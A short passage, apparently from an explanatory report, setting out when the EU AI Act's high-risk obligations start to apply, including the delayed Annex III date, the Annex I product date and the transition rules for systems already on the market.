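None of these duties applies yet. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.
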